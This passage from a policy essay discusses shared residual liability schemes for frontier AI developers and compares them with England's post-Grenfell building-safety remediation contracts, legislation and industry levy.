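Competitors would have a reason to insist on the comprehensive safety programme if they had to pay what the developer couldn't. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, all the others cover the rest. Friedman bases the idea on US state insurance guaranty associations, in which insurers pay the claims that a failed competitor owes.

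Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this with a formula that includes compute, the number of model parameters and revenue from AI products. Suppose a catastrophe costs $50 billion and the developer responsible can pay only $20 billion. Three other developers, with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, would cover the remaining $30 billion by paying $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. If the middle company had reduced its score to 20 beforehand, it would have paid about $6.7 billion.

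But the formula's inputs are poor measures of safety. A developer that adds a good filter has the same compute, parameters and revenue as before, so its share doesn't fall. If shares were based on independent test scores, the filter would lower the developer's share, and the tests could also cover its older models still in circulation.

Friedman expects the scheme to make developers watch one another. In Ramakrishnan's example, up to $195 billion of the damage would now fall on competitors. If the developer moved from the basic to the comprehensive programme, the competitors' expected loss would drop by about $1.8 billion. That is more than nine times the extra price, so they would have good reason to demand the better programme or help pay for it. Friedman suggests that developers could sign safety agreements, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour and form mutual insurance clubs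 like those of large US law firms. This cooperation might need an exemption from antitrust rules. It is less clear how far competitors would let one another inspect their unreleased models.

The obvious worry is moral hazard, meaning that a company takes more risks if others will pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer pay until it has nothing left before anyone else contributes. But he warns that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology, so the others could step in earlier, for example above a fixed amount, and treat their payments as a loan that the responsible company must repay. He also points out that companies already take risks at others' expense, because victims bear whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay. Under his scheme, competitors would bear that cost instead,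 and they are better able to do something about it.

If the scheme covered evaluation or repair, it would need a different trigger, because it would make no sense to wait for a developer to go bankrupt before paying for a $600,000 test and filter. Other developers could instead pay when the responsible company had closed or had missed the regulator's deadline. The fund could then recover the money from the company if it still existed. These bills would be smaller and more regular than those for a catastrophe, so collecting a yearly contribution in advance would be cheaper than invoicing separately for each old model.

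The scheme would also need a duty to test or repair, because Friedman's proposal only passes on a liability that a court has already found. Moral hazard would probably be minor for tests, since few companies would build a more dangerous model just to get a free evaluation. It would be a bigger problem for repairs, because a developer could move its old models to a subsidiary with no money and let the subsidiary fail. To prevent this, the law could hold the parent company responsible, as climate laws modeled on CERCLA do with affiliated companies.

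To repair a closed model, the fund would also need its weights, perhaps from a copy that a trusted third party had agreed to keep. Competitors paying into the fund might prefer to withdraw an old model, even if a repair was better for its users, because withdrawal would usually cost the fund less.

### Unsafe buildings in England

To fix unsafe blocks of flats, England already combines repairs by the original developers with a levy on the building industry. In June 2017, a fire spread through the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Inspectors then found dangerous cladding on thousands of other blocks, and many flat owners faced repair bills they could not afford. Some of the companies that had built the blocks no longer existed.

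The government asked large housebuilders to sign a contract to repair dangerous fire safety defects in their own buildings. The contract covers blocks at least 11 metres high that they built or refurbished in the 30 years before April 2022, and more than 50 companies have signed. If an eligible company refuses, the government can stop it from starting major developments or getting official approval for finished buildings. In 2022 the government expected these repairs to cost the companies at least £2 billion.

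The Building Safety Act 2022 also gave people more time to sue over badly built homes. The limit rose from six years to 30 years for homes finished before 28 June 2022, and to 15 years for later ones. A tribunal can also order a developer, or a company connected with it, to contribute to repairs if that is "just and equitable". This stops a group of companies from leaving the bill with a subsidiary that has no money. In January 2025, a tribunal used this power to make more than 70 connected companies jointly and severally liable for about £13 million of repairs to a tower in Stevenage.

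In 2025, the Court of Appeal held in *Triathlon Homes*, a case about the athletes' village built for the 2012 Olympics, that a contribution order can include costs from before the Act came into force. In *URS v BDW*, decided the same year, a housebuilder had repaired defective blocks that it no longer owned, after the legal deadline for suing it had passed. The engineers who designed the blocks argued that the housebuilder had paid voluntarily and so could not recover the cost from them. The Supreme Court held that no general rule prevents such recovery, so a housebuilder can make a building safe first and sue the designers afterwards. A similar rule for AI would let Cursor repair an inherited flaw promptly without giving up a claim against Moonshot.

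A levy helps pay for repairs to buildings that no developer repairs. Under regulations made in 2025, it starts on 1 October 2026, and the government expects it to raise about £3.4 billion over ten years. Builders pay for each square metre of most new housing projects with at least ten homes, at half the usual rate on previously developed land. Large housebuilders have also paid an extra 4% tax on profits above £25 million since 2022. A new builder therefore helps pay to repair blocks it had nothing to do with, as a new AI developer would for earlier models under a levy for orphan models.

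The scheme has been slow and expensive. In November 2024, the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported an estimated total cost of £16.6 billion. The government had promised to limit the taxpayers' share to £5.1 billion. The Office also warned that the government might not yet have identified up to 60% of the affected buildings. By mid-2025, eight years after the fire, the government was monitoring about 5,200 blocks. Work had started on roughly half of them and was complete on about a third.

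An AI scheme would need a much shorter look-back period, because few models from before 2023 are worth repairing. It would also need a faster way to find the models, such as a public register that developers had to update. England's strongest threat is a ban on new building, and the AI equivalent would be to bar a developer from selling new models until it had repaired its old ones. That would put heavy pressure on OpenAI or Google, which need to sell each new model, but very little on a group that had uploaded one set of weights and had nothing else to sell.
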